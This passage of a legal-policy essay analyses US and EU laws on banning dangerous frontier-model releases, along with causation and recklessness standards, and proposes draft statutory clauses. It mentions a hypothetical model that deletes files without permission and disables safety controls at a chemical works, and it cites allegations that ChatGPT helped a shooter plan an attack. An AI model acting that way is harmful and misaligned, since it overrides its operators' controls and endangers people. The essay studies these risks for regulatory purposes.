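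New York's legislature passed a shorter version of the ban the following year. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the RAISE Act as passed, forbade a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". "Deploy" covered both using the model and making it available, with exceptions for training, evaluation and legal compliance. If the developer owned the chemical works, the ban would have applied to its decision to put the model in charge.

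The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction to enforce the ban before any harm occurred, but might not have known in time that one was needed. The developer had to send the attorney general its safety protocol before deployment, but it only had to record and keep the test results. An official could have read how the company intended to test its model without learning that the results were alarming. A law with this kind of ban should require developers to submit the results too, early enough for officials to read them before deployment.

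New York later removed the ban. Governor Hochul had signed the Act on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the amendments removed the ban. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The Assembly's version of the amendment, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the entire earlier article and narrows "deploy" to making a model available to a third party. It contains one bar on release, which forbids a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not how dangerous the model is.

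### Published frameworks and the EU's Code

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies on publication. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies and how it decides whether to deploy. It must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment with each new frontier model. An analysis for the California State Assembly records that amendments turned what had been "safety and security protocols" into these frameworks and confined them to large developers. New York has now copied the law's main requirements.

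A developer's framework can work as a release ban that the developer sets for itself. Under the New York State Legislature's text, a developer must comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. If a company promises in its framework not to release any model that gives novices substantial help with pathogens, and then releases one, the state needs to prove only that the company made that promise and broke it.

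But a company can avoid this by promising very little or by changing what it promised. A developer that materially modifies its framework has thirty days to publish the new version and a justification, so it could loosen a rule, release the model the next day and explain the change three weeks later.

The EU's Code of Practice gives the developer's own judgement more force. A signatory assesses its model's systemic risks, decides whether they are acceptable, and undertakes not to go ahead if they aren't. Schwab and colleagues call this a "process obligation not to proceed". Under the RAISE Act as passed, a New York court would have judged for itself whether the risk was unreasonable, whereas under the Code the provider makes that judgement and officials mostly examine how the provider reached it. A provider willing to take large risks could follow every step and still release a model that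 most experts would hold back.

CSIS notes that the Code requires signatories to use outside evaluators, unless the model resembles one already considered safe enough or they can't find suitable experts. The Code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the EU's AI Act obliges providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing, and the European AI Office can supervise them and impose fines. Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction in their sample outside the EU that had given its AI evaluation institute the power to act on its findings.

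### Review before release

Another kind of release ban makes release conditional on an official review, which avoids the argument over what is unreasonable. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, a developer would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before first releasing it, and again before releasing a substantially modified version. The agency would have thirty days, and possibly thirty more, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Release would then generally depend on whether the developer had carried out the agency's recommendations.

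Breaches of this rule would be much easier to prove. The state would have to show that the company released the model without a review or ignored what the reviewers recommended. The difficult judgement would remain, but specialists with access to the model would make it before release, when it can still change what happens.

The bill's main weakness is its deadline. If the government doesn't finish the required review in time, the developer may deploy, so an understaffed agency could let through a model that nobody had properly examined. But without a deadline, officials could block a product indefinitely by doing nothing. A better compromise would allow hosted access at the deadline but keep the weights unpublished until the review is complete, because the developer can withdraw a hosted model if reviewers later find a serious problem. According to MeriTalk, the review also doesn't cover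 harmful conduct that no user requested, unless it counts as a cyber threat, so it might miss the danger at the chemical works.

An earlier Senate bill required developers to take part in testing before releasing a model, but did not require the model to pass. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a compulsory Department of Energy testing programme for developers above a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The text on congress.wiki forbids anyone to deploy an advanced system without taking part in the programme and supplying the required information. Under that wording, a developer that cooperated fully could release a model with alarming test results.

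The Trump administration has kept review voluntary. Its interest in review grew after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. CSIS reports that the White House briefly explored a process for proving such models safe before release. The executive order that followed on 2 June invites developers to give the government access to a model for up to thirty days before they share it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk, the order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance.

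Voluntary review may still cover much of the frontier. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI all have testing agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's evaluation body. But a developer can legally decline testing, and one that expects a bad result has the most reason to do so.

### Whether publication is enough

Under the California approach, a developer can publish an honest assessment that its model could help someone kill thousands of people and then release the model, provided that its own framework allows this. Publication helps by giving customers, journalists and officials a chance to react. But the amended New York text lets a developer publish its report "concurrently with" deployment. If the developer releases the model's weights at the same time as the report, the warning comes too late for anyone to act on it.

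Competition strengthens the argument for a ban, because a company that holds back alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace of AI development, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him, as WLRN reports. A release ban would bind all American developers at once. Dangerous weights could still come from abroad, for example from a Chinese developer that never operates in the United States, but the ban would reduce the number of possible sources.

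Supporters of laws that require only transparency can reply that nobody yet knows how to measure these risks well enough to punish people for them. A developer told to avoid "unreasonable" risk may not learn what counts as unreasonable until it loses in court. Large companies can tolerate that uncertainty, but smaller ones may abandon useful products, including medical ones. A ban might also encourage developers to test less, because their own test results would be the best evidence against them. Reports would help legislators write a better rule later, and legislatures have shown that they can pass reporting requirements. In CSIS's comparison of state bills, the most demanding proposals failed, while those close to existing industry practice became law.

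The incentive to avoid testing is a serious problem, but the law can counter it by requiring tests. The RAISE Act as passed required developers to record any tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and a statute could also make release without adequate testing a breach in itself. The uncertainty is harder to remove. Courts already apply standards of reasonableness to many dangerous trades, but they have had far more accidents to learn from in those trades. Waiting for better evidence is also risky. According to an analysis of SB 53 for the California State Assembly, delay could leave society unprepared, or make mitigation impossible if capabilities suddenly leapt ahead.

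The political record shows which measures legislatures will pass, but it is little evidence of which would prevent an attack. CSIS calls the widely accepted measures a minimum common denominator. It cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. That finding predates SB 53's entry into force, so it is stronger evidence against relying on firms' goodwill than against compulsory publication.

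Publication backed by an emergency power might be enough for hosted models, where a developer can respond to an early warning, but not for open-weight releases, which leave no time to respond. A drafter who can't get a general release ban through a legislature should at least seek one that covers open-weight releases.

### Which models and developers to cover

Most drafts cover a model if its training used more than a set amount of computation. This measure is attractive because the developer knows the amount used and can predict it before training starts. Some laws add cost or revenue tests, mainly to exempt small companies.

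| Law or bill | Which models | Which developers | Provision for smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute | Anyone who trains a covered model | Models fine-tuned from a covered one with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost over $10 million |
| RAISE Act as passed | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute | Those that have spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models | Models distilled from a frontier model at a cost over $5 million |
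| SB 53 and RAISE Act as amended | General-purpose foundation models over 10^26 operations | Main duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | None |
| EU AI Act, highest tier | General-purpose models presumed to qualify above 10^25 operations | Any provider | The AI Office can designate a model below the threshold |

Using Epoch AI's estimates, CSIS counted only three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The true number above 10^26 is probably higher. Mythos isn't among the three, presumably because outsiders lack the information to estimate its training compute. A developer must apply the threshold to the compute it actually used, but a regulator may have trouble checking that figure.

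Cost is a worse measure than computation because the price of computation falls. A run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million when the price is one dollar for every 10^18 operations. If the price halves, a model needs twice as much computation to meet SB 1047's cost test, even though the original model is just as dangerous. New York dropped the cost test in its amendments.

The revenue test creates a different gap. As Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains, it replaced a test based on compute spending. The new test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a new company with billions from investors and few sales could release a frontier model without publishing a framework or an assessment of catastrophic risk. The company would still have to publish a basic report on the model and tell the state about any critical safety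 incident. A developer that gives its weights away may also have little revenue, even though nobody can reverse its release.

Smaller models made from larger ones are another problem. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the small model may keep much of the large one's ability at a fraction of the cost. The RAISE Act as passed covered distillation by name. CSIS pointed out that other techniques might produce equally capable small models. The amended law no longer mentions distillation.

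Fine-tuning may also fall outside the law. The New York State Legislature's text counts the computing power used for both the original training and later modifications when measuring a model, but it defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the required amount of computing power. A small laboratory that downloads a frontier model and trains it further on virology papers has used only a little, so it probably isn't a frontier developer, regardless of what its version of the model can do.

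The hardest case is the one Newsom raised, a small, specialised model that is still dangerous. Suppose a start-up trains a model solely on virus genomes and laboratory measurements, using a thousandth of the computation of a frontier model, and the model is good at suggesting changes that help a virus spread. The company's revenue and the model's training compute are both far below SB 53's thresholds. The model is also too specialised to count as a foundation model, so it would remain outside the law even if the compute threshold were lowered. The EU's power to designate smaller models probably wouldn't cover it either, because the relevant part of the AI Act concerns general-purpose models.

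Newsom was right about this gap, but his veto didn't close it. SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the compute threshold and added a requirement that a model be general-purpose, which SB 1047 didn't have. CSIS notes that the final bill also dropped a provision requiring the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers posed a substantial catastrophic risk. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state engaged in academic research on AI models, and one of them could easily produce a specialised biology model.

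A drafter can deal with much of this by separating the prohibition from the paperwork. Frameworks, audits and regular reports are expensive, and it makes sense to reserve them for large developers. The ban on dangerous releases doesn't need the same limit. With the standard of fault still to be added, the clause could read:

> No developer of any size may release a model, or use it except for training, evaluation or compliance with the law, if doing so would create an unreasonable catastrophic risk. Before releasing a model designed to predict or alter the properties of dangerous pathogens, a developer must have it tested for that risk, however little computation was used to train it.

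The definition of catastrophic risk would have to cover the developer's own use as well as release, and apply to specialised models. Universities could keep an exemption for research inside the laboratory, but not for putting a model's weights online.

Small developers will object that they cannot know whether a model is dangerous and that the threat of prosecution will drive them out of biology. The burden would be slight for most of them, because a model that reads X-rays or forecasts crop yields would not help anyone cause a pandemic. The objection is stronger for vaccine researchers, whose models may have to predict how a virus will evolve. They would need affordable testing, and a government that imposes the duty should probably pay for it.

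## When a developer answers for an attack carried out by someone else

A release ban can apply before anyone is harmed, but courts still have to consider causation. The bills define catastrophic risk as a risk that the model will "materially contribute" to mass casualties, so a court judging a release has to decide what part the model would play in a hypothetical attack. After a real attack, prosecutors or the families of those killed must prove how the model contributed.

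A ban on models that "foreseeably enable" mass killing sets three tests. The model must make a difference to the outcome, which lawyers call cause in fact. A reasonable developer must be able to anticipate harm of that kind. And the attacker's own decision to kill must not relieve the developer of legal responsibility for the deaths.

### Cause in fact

The usual test, known as the but-for test, is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. In the airport case, the developer would argue that the attacker was determined and would eventually have succeeded using textbooks, and nobody could verify whether that was true.

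The Supreme Court applied the but-for test strictly in *Burrage v. United States* (2014). A dealer sold heroin to a man who died after taking it with several other drugs, and federal law imposed a much longer sentence if death "results from" the drug supplied. Experts testified that the heroin had contributed to the death but could not say that the man would have lived without it. The Court held that contributing to the death was not enough, at least where the heroin would not have killed him by itself, and noted that Congress could have written "contributes to" in the statute. A drafter who puts "cause" or "results from" into a criminal AI statute should therefore expect courts to require proof beyond reasonable doubt that the deaths would not have happened without the developer's conduct.

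How well prosecutors can prove that a model helped the attacker depends on how the developer released it. If the developer hosted the model, its logs may show, for example, that the attacker's cultures failed for three months until the model diagnosed the fault. If the attacker downloaded the weights, prosecutors may have only general statistics about how much such models help, which are weaker evidence.

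### Foreseeability

Courts generally ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, not its details, so the developer didn't need to predict an airport or this particular man. In *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), the Florida Supreme Court distinguished foreseeability in duty from foreseeability in causation. A duty of care arises when someone's conduct creates a general, foreseeable risk to others, while causation depends on whether the conduct foreseeably and substantially produced the specific injury. Frontier developers will struggle to deny the general risk, since several have published frameworks that name biological weapons as a danger.

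A drafter should distinguish foreseeable attacks from probable ones. The "probable consequence" test in New York's original RAISE Act treated them as the same. Perhaps one user in ten million will try to start a pandemic. A developer could foresee that and still truthfully say that no such attack was probable.

### The attacker's own crime

Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's deliberate crime. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American civil liability, treats an intentional crime as breaking the causal chain unless the defendant should have realised that its conduct created an opportunity for such a crime. More specifically, a third person's act doesn't excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that act is the hazard that makes the defendant's conduct negligent. If a statute bans a release because attackers may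 use the model, an attack is the hazard that justifies the ban, so it should not break the causal chain. The statute should state this, because courts have not always sided with victims.

After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, victims sued companies that had made ammonium nitrate fertiliser, the kind used in the bomb. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court rejected the case. It reasoned partly that the manufacturers couldn't reasonably have foreseen the crime, because very few people could make such a complicated bomb. That reasoning works against the developer of an AI model that supplies the missing expertise, because the model enlarges the group of people who can commit the crime. The developer may also have test results that measure the increase.

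Suppliers are more likely to be held liable when they have a warning about a particular customer. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court allowed a negligence claim against a shop that had sold a rifle to a very drunk man, who then shot his former girlfriend. A host that has read a user's threats is in a similar position to the shop. A developer that publishes weights never deals with the customer, so its position is closer to the fertiliser company's.

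### Three precedents on helping a crime

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub, in which a gunman for the Islamic State killed 39 people. A victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting the group by letting it recruit and raise funds on their platforms. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and found that the companies had merely treated the Islamic State like any other user. The plaintiffs also hadn't connected the platforms to the planning of the attack.

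Some of this reasoning doesn't fit a model that answers an attacker's questions. Twitter's software passed on what other people had written, but a model writes new advice for the person asking, and a chat log can link that advice to a specific step in the attack. The Court also treated knowledge and assistance as a sliding scale, so unusually direct help might make up for weaker evidence of knowledge. A plaintiff would still need some evidence that the developer knew, and a developer usually doesn't know about the conversation.

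In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico accused American gunmakers of aiding illegal sales by dealers who supplied drug cartels. A federal statute shields gunmakers from most suits over criminal misuse of their products, so Mexico relied on an exception for companies that knowingly break gun laws. The Court again ruled unanimously against the plaintiff. Mexico had not identified specific illegal sales that the companies aided, and a company doesn't become an accomplice by knowing that some dealers break the law and failing to police them.

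Open-weight release is closely comparable, since the developer also knows that some of the people who take its product may be criminals but not which ones. However, the Court never decided whether the gunmakers' conduct was a legally sufficient cause of Mexico's losses. Congress has also passed no equivalent statute for AI developers, so victims can bring the ordinary negligence claims that gunmakers mostly escape.

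*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) is the closest case on liability for publishing instructions. Paladin published *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, and a man who had bought it followed many of its directions when he murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse. A federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not protect the publisher from a claim of aiding and abetting murder. The case settled before trial.

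The decision establishes that words sold to the general public can count as assistance to a buyer the seller has never heard of. A model may help an attacker more than a book would, because he can tell it what went wrong and ask again. But Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of the motion, that it intended criminals to use the manual to plan and carry out murders. The judges warned that free speech might bar liability if a publisher only foresaw, or even knew, that readers could misuse its information. A developer that trained its model to refuse requests for help with an attack has good evidence that it intended to prevent such use.

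All three decisions concern accomplices, so they depend on a state of mind that a merely reckless developer lacks. They do not prevent a legislature from criminalising the developer's own decision to release a model, though *Rice* shows that lawmakers will have to answer the free speech objection.

### The Florida proceedings

Florida is now testing several of these theories in a lawsuit against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the accused, Phoenix Ikner, asked ChatGPT how many people he would have to kill to become notorious and when the student union was busiest. ChatGPT allegedly told him that Friday evenings were especially busy and, minutes before the shooting, explained how to operate his Glock pistol.

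In April 2026, Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI and ChatGPT. He relies on a rule that anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. He argued that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026).

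But the theory is weak because ChatGPT is not a person. Florida's standard jury instruction requires an accomplice to have consciously intended that the crime be committed, so prosecutors would probably have to show that someone at OpenAI had that intent. In WPTV's *Florida AG opens OpenAI investigation after ChatGPT records surface in FSU shooting*, the company said it identified the account after learning of the shooting and then gave the information to police. If no employee saw the conversations before the shooting, nobody there could have intended to help. Prosecutors have subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats, along with lists of staff and managers. Those records might show that managers tolerated a known danger, but that would be evidence of recklessness, not intent.

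The civil suit that Florida filed on 1 June against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, doesn't require proof of intent to kill. Its ten counts include negligence, gross negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. In the negligence count, the Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that violence was a foreseeable result and that OpenAI's failings were "the proximate cause and a substantial factor".

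Cause in fact is hard to prove here because a student can see for himself when a building is busy and can easily find instructions for firing a common pistol. The state would do better to argue that OpenAI should have noticed the danger and stopped the conversation or called the police, since intervening might have prevented the shooting even if the information made no difference. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI responded to a similar claim in a separate federal suit by arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

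OpenAI has said publicly that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*). In October it asked the federal court to dismiss three suits over the shooting. It argued that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product, which would defeat claims based on a defective product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A victim's widow has replied that the First Amendment doesn't shield the company (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

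No ruling on the merits has been reported yet. In September, a federal judge returned the state's suit to the Florida courts (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Two weeks later, Uthmeier requested a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The request cites the Hugging Face break-in among other incidents (La Nación, *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA*). On 25 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* that the company had also moved to dismiss the victims' amended claims. The Florida Attorney General's Office described the criminal investigation as ongoing in June, and no charge has been reported since.

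Uthmeier also wants new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). If the legislature doesn't define "aid or abet", courts will probably interpret the new law as requiring intent, as existing law on aiding and abetting does.

If OpenAI won on causation, the ruling would be a poor guide to a case about an engineered pandemic. Shooting people takes no rare expertise, so the model's advice may have made no difference. A beginner trying to grow and alter a virus has far more to learn, and a model's help may be the reason he succeeds.

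### Choosing the verb

Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of success without the model and a 6% chance with it, and that the model never spoils an attempt that would otherwise have worked. Of every hundred attackers who use the model, six succeed, and two of those would have succeeded anyway. The chance that a successful attack would have failed without the model is therefore four in six, or about 67%.

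The chance that the attack would have failed without the model is 1 − 1/R, where R is the attacker's chance of success with the model divided by the chance without it. This exceeds one half when R exceeds 2, which is why American courts hearing claims about toxic chemicals often look for evidence that exposure more than doubled the risk of disease. Here R is 3, so the chance is two in three. That could satisfy a civil court, which asks what is more likely than not, although some judges distrust statistics alone. But the remaining one-in-three chance that the attack would have succeeded anyway is a reasonable doubt, which rules out a criminal conviction.

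| Verb | Likely meaning | Attacker's chance rises from 2% to 6% | Another available model gives the same help |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cause" | The attack would have failed without the model | Probably yes in a civil case; no in a criminal case on these figures alone | No, if he would probably have used the other model |
| "Enable" | Either made the attack possible, or merely gave him some means | No on the first reading, because he already had a 2% chance; yes on the second | The same dispute, with a better argument for the developer |
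| "Materially enable" | Gave him means that mattered | Probably yes | Uncertain |
| "Materially contribute" | Gave help that he used and that played a significant part | Yes, if he used the help in the attack | Probably yes, though the developer would dispute "materially" |

"Enable" on its own is the worst wording for the law. It could mean making an otherwise impossible attack possible, which covers almost nothing, since few attacks are strictly impossible without a model. It could also mean contributing to an attack in any way, which would cover even the maker of the attacker's laptop. "Materially enable" excludes the laptop maker, but a developer could still argue that nobody can enable what was already possible.

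The phrase "materially contribute" avoids that argument, but the statute needs a standard for "materially." The developer would stress that the chance of success rose by only four percentage points and that 94% of attempts still fail, while the prosecutor would stress that the chance tripled. Both are correct, but neither description is enough alone. For example, a chance that rises from one in a billion to one in a million has grown a thousandfold but is still tiny. The statute can settle this by applying the same "probability and magnitude" test used to decide whether a risk is material.

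The rival model makes causation harder to prove. If the attacker would certainly have used it, his chance without the defendant's model would also have been 6%, so the defendant's model made no difference. Usually nobody can be certain, so let q be the probability that he would have used the rival model. His chance without the defendant's model is then 2% + 4q%, and the probability that this model made the difference is 4(1 − q)/6. That falls to one half when q is one quarter. So a developer could defeat a civil claim based on these figures by showing a one-in-four chance that the attacker would have used the rival model.

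If two companies publish equally helpful models, both can escape liability, which is perverse because together they tripled the attacker's chance of success. The developer of the model he used can argue that he would otherwise have used the other one. Courts have long rejected this argument when two fires merge and destroy a house that either would have burned down alone, and they hold that each fire was a cause. The developer would object that the fire cases are different because both fires reached the house, while the attacker used only one model. A legislature should settle that question in the law rather than leave it until after a pandemic.

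"Materially contribute" is therefore the best verb for a ban on release, provided that the statute also includes two rules. First, as in the definition of harm, the court should be able to consider whether another model gives similar help, but this should not be a complete defence. Second, a third person's crime should not break the causal link if it is the kind of crime that made the release dangerous.

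Critics could object that contributing to an attack is too weak a link to justify severe punishment, and *Burrage* gives that objection some support. A sensible compromise is to use "materially contribute" as the test for the ban and require but-for causation before a court adds a heavier sentence for actual deaths.

A court faces an easier question on the day of release than after an attack. If fifty people would attempt an attack and the model raises each person's chance of success from 2% to 6%, the expected number of successful attacks rises from one to three. The prosecutor can rely on that expected increase without showing which of the fifty would have failed without the model.

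## Recklessness and the other standards of fault

A criminal court judging a release has to consider the developer's state of mind as well as the model's part in an attack. The level of fault the law requires largely determines which releases it can punish.

American drafters usually begin with the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), a template for state legislatures that the Institute completed in 1962. It has no legal force of its own, but by 1983 thirty-four states had enacted new criminal codes that it influenced. Congress has never adopted an equivalent, so a federal AI bill needs its own definitions of fault.

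### One release judged by five standards

Suppose a developer is about to publish the weights of a general-purpose model when its biologists report that the model gives beginners real help with a dangerous virus. They estimate a one-in-a-thousand chance that somebody will use it to start an outbreak, which would probably kill a million people. The chief executive reads the report and publishes the weights the next morning because a rival is about to launch.

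| Standard | What it requires | This release |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the deaths is the developer's conscious object | Not met, because the developer wants customers |
| Knowledge | The developer is aware that deaths are practically certain | Not met, because it thinks them very unlikely |
| Recklessness | The developer consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Probably met, if a one-in-a-thousand risk counts as "substantial" |
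| Negligence | The developer should have been aware of such a risk | Probably met, even if nobody had written the report, provided that a reasonable developer would have looked |
| Strict liability | Nothing about the developer's state of mind or care | Met once the harm occurs, even if the best tests had found no danger |

A law that requires recklessness also covers worse fault, so it would apply to a developer that wanted people to die. Requiring purpose or knowledge would leave the gap in the weapons offences open, since hardly any developer expects a massacre with near certainty. Prison is a harsh response to a danger that never occurred to anyone, so a standard lower than recklessness is easier to defend for civil penalties. The release bans in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act carried civil penalties and applied to an "unreasonable" risk whether or not the developer had noticed it.

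Under the *Model Penal Code*, if an offence does not mention fault, the prosecutor must prove at least recklessness. If it mentions fault once, the requirement normally applies to every material element. Under a law against "recklessly releasing a pathogen model without testing it", the prosecutor would have to prove that the defendant was reckless about whether the model was a pathogen model, as well as about the missing test. Specifying the fault for each element separately is safer than relying on these defaults.

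### The four parts of recklessness

Section 2.02(2)(c) of the Code adds to the definition in the table that disregarding the risk must be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. A prosecutor therefore has to prove that the risk was substantial and unjustified, that the defendant was aware of it, and that disregarding it was a gross deviation.

Awareness means that the developer actually noticed the risk, as the chief executive who read the biologists' report plainly did. Several developers have written that AI could help people make biological weapons, but it would be harder to convict on such general statements alone, because the prosecutor must show awareness of the risk from the particular release. An executive who sincerely believed that the safeguards had removed the danger did not consciously disregard it.

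The same is true in English law. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged eleven and twelve set fire to newspapers behind a shop and left, expecting the fire to burn out. It spread and did about £1 million of damage. Under the law at the time, the jury had to decide whether the risk would have been obvious to a reasonable adult, and it convicted them. The House of Lords quashed the convictions. It held that a defendant is reckless only if he was aware of the risk and it was unreasonable to take it in the circumstances known to him. Lord Bingham thought a person who genuinely fails to see a risk may be stupid or unimaginative, but should not be convicted of a serious crime for that.

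Requiring awareness of the risk is fair to children, but it also favors a company whose executives are too optimistic to recognize the danger. In practice, jurors infer awareness from the warnings a defendant received, and they may not believe an executive who claims to have dismissed a detailed report from his own biologists. They are more likely to believe him if the report was vague, which gives a badly run company a reason to keep its reports vague.

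If the offence requires actual deaths, the harm must also fall within the risk that the developer noticed, or at least be of the same kind and not too remote. If the developer in the chemical works case knew only that its model sometimes deleted files without permission, the gas deaths would probably fall outside that risk. They would fall within it if the developer knew that the model had disabled safety controls during testing.

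The Code gives no figure for a "substantial" risk. A one-in-six chance of killing someone, as in Russian roulette, is clearly enough, but a defence lawyer would argue that one in a thousand is not, however many people might die. The Code refers to the "nature and degree" of the risk only when it explains gross deviation. A new statute can settle this with the same "probability and magnitude" test that it uses for a material risk. The English test has no minimum. Awareness of a small risk is enough if taking it was unreasonable, so the test is a better model for unlikely but enormous dangers.

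Whether a risk was justified depends on what the developer hoped to gain. Faster vaccine research counts for much more than beating a rival by a week. The court should also consider how much of that gain a safer option would have provided, since hosted access might have given vaccine researchers nearly everything they needed. The court should decide for itself whether the risk was justified, because requiring proof that the developer believed it was unjustified would make it hardest to convict the companies most convinced of their own importance.

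The requirement of a gross deviation protects people who make ordinary mistakes. The Code compares the defendant with a law-abiding person, not with the average company in its industry, so a developer can be reckless even if every competitor would have done the same. Common practice is still useful evidence for the defence, especially while no law specifies which tests a developer must run. A statutory list of tests would make a gross deviation much easier to recognise.

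### What a company knows

A company has no mind of its own, so the law has to attribute people's knowledge to it. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) contrasts two approaches. US federal law holds a company responsible for what employees do within the scope of their jobs and for its benefit. English law holds it responsible if a senior manager committed the offence while acting within their authority. The *Model Penal Code* is closer to the English approach for most serious crimes, because it requires that the board or a senior manager authorised, performed or recklessly tolerated the offence.

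These rules work when one person knew enough, as the chief executive did, but they are less helpful when the knowledge is spread across several people. Suppose a biologist knows that the model can diagnose failed virus cultures, an engineer knows that the filter for such questions is broken, and a product manager knows that the launch will go ahead without account checks. Nobody has noticed the risk because these facts haven't been put together.

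Some American courts have added employees' knowledge together. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by using several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals. A federal appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew. Another appeals court rejected that approach in 2010, in a civil fraud case against the contractor SAIC.

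Even if a court adds the three facts together, it may not find recklessness, because knowing the facts that make a release dangerous is different from recognising the danger and going ahead anyway. The better solution would be a statute requiring the developer to give all its test results and known safeguard failures to one named senior officer, who must approve the release in writing. The officer's knowledge would then count as the company's, and a prosecutor would not have to reconstruct it from hundreds of messages.

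### The incentive not to test

A recklessness standard gives developers more reason not to test, because a developer that finds a danger becomes aware of the risk, while one that never looks may be only negligent. Ramakrishnan warns in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that civil liability also discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks that the public relies on them to find. He therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to check that developers are investigating properly.

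Other dangerous industries have had the same problem. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found Japan's nuclear governance before the Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Serious safety problems persisted even though the industry followed its formal procedures.

One remedy is to treat wilful blindness as knowledge. Under section 2.02(7) of the *Model Penal Code*, a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court also required that the defendant have taken deliberate steps to avoid learning the fact.

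This rule would apply to an executive who suspected that a model could guide a beginner through making a virus and cancelled the test to avoid finding out. But it would add little to a recklessness offence, because an executive with that suspicion is already aware of a risk. It would not apply to a developer that thought the danger improbable or never considered it. The rule also concerns existing facts, such as the model's abilities, and not predictions, such as whether a stranger will someday use the model in an attack. Even a well-informed developer may put the chance of such an attack far below "high probability".

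A duty to test is the stronger remedy because the prosecutor need not prove what the developer knew. Slabe accepts strict liability for regulatory breaches such as missing a reporting deadline or releasing a model without a required audit. The *Model Penal Code* also allows offences that require no proof of fault, but only if the punishment is no worse than a fine or other civil penalty. The fine would have to exceed what a company could earn by skipping the test, and officials would have to specify the tests precisely enough to stop developers from running easy ones.

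With these pieces added to the release ban, the provision on fault could read:

> A developer that breaches the ban is liable to a civil penalty whether or not it was aware of the risk. It commits a crime if it was aware of the risk and if taking that risk, given its probability and magnitude, was a gross deviation from the conduct of a law-abiding developer. Releasing a model without the required tests is a separate offence, punishable by a fine.

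### Existing offences that punish risk alone

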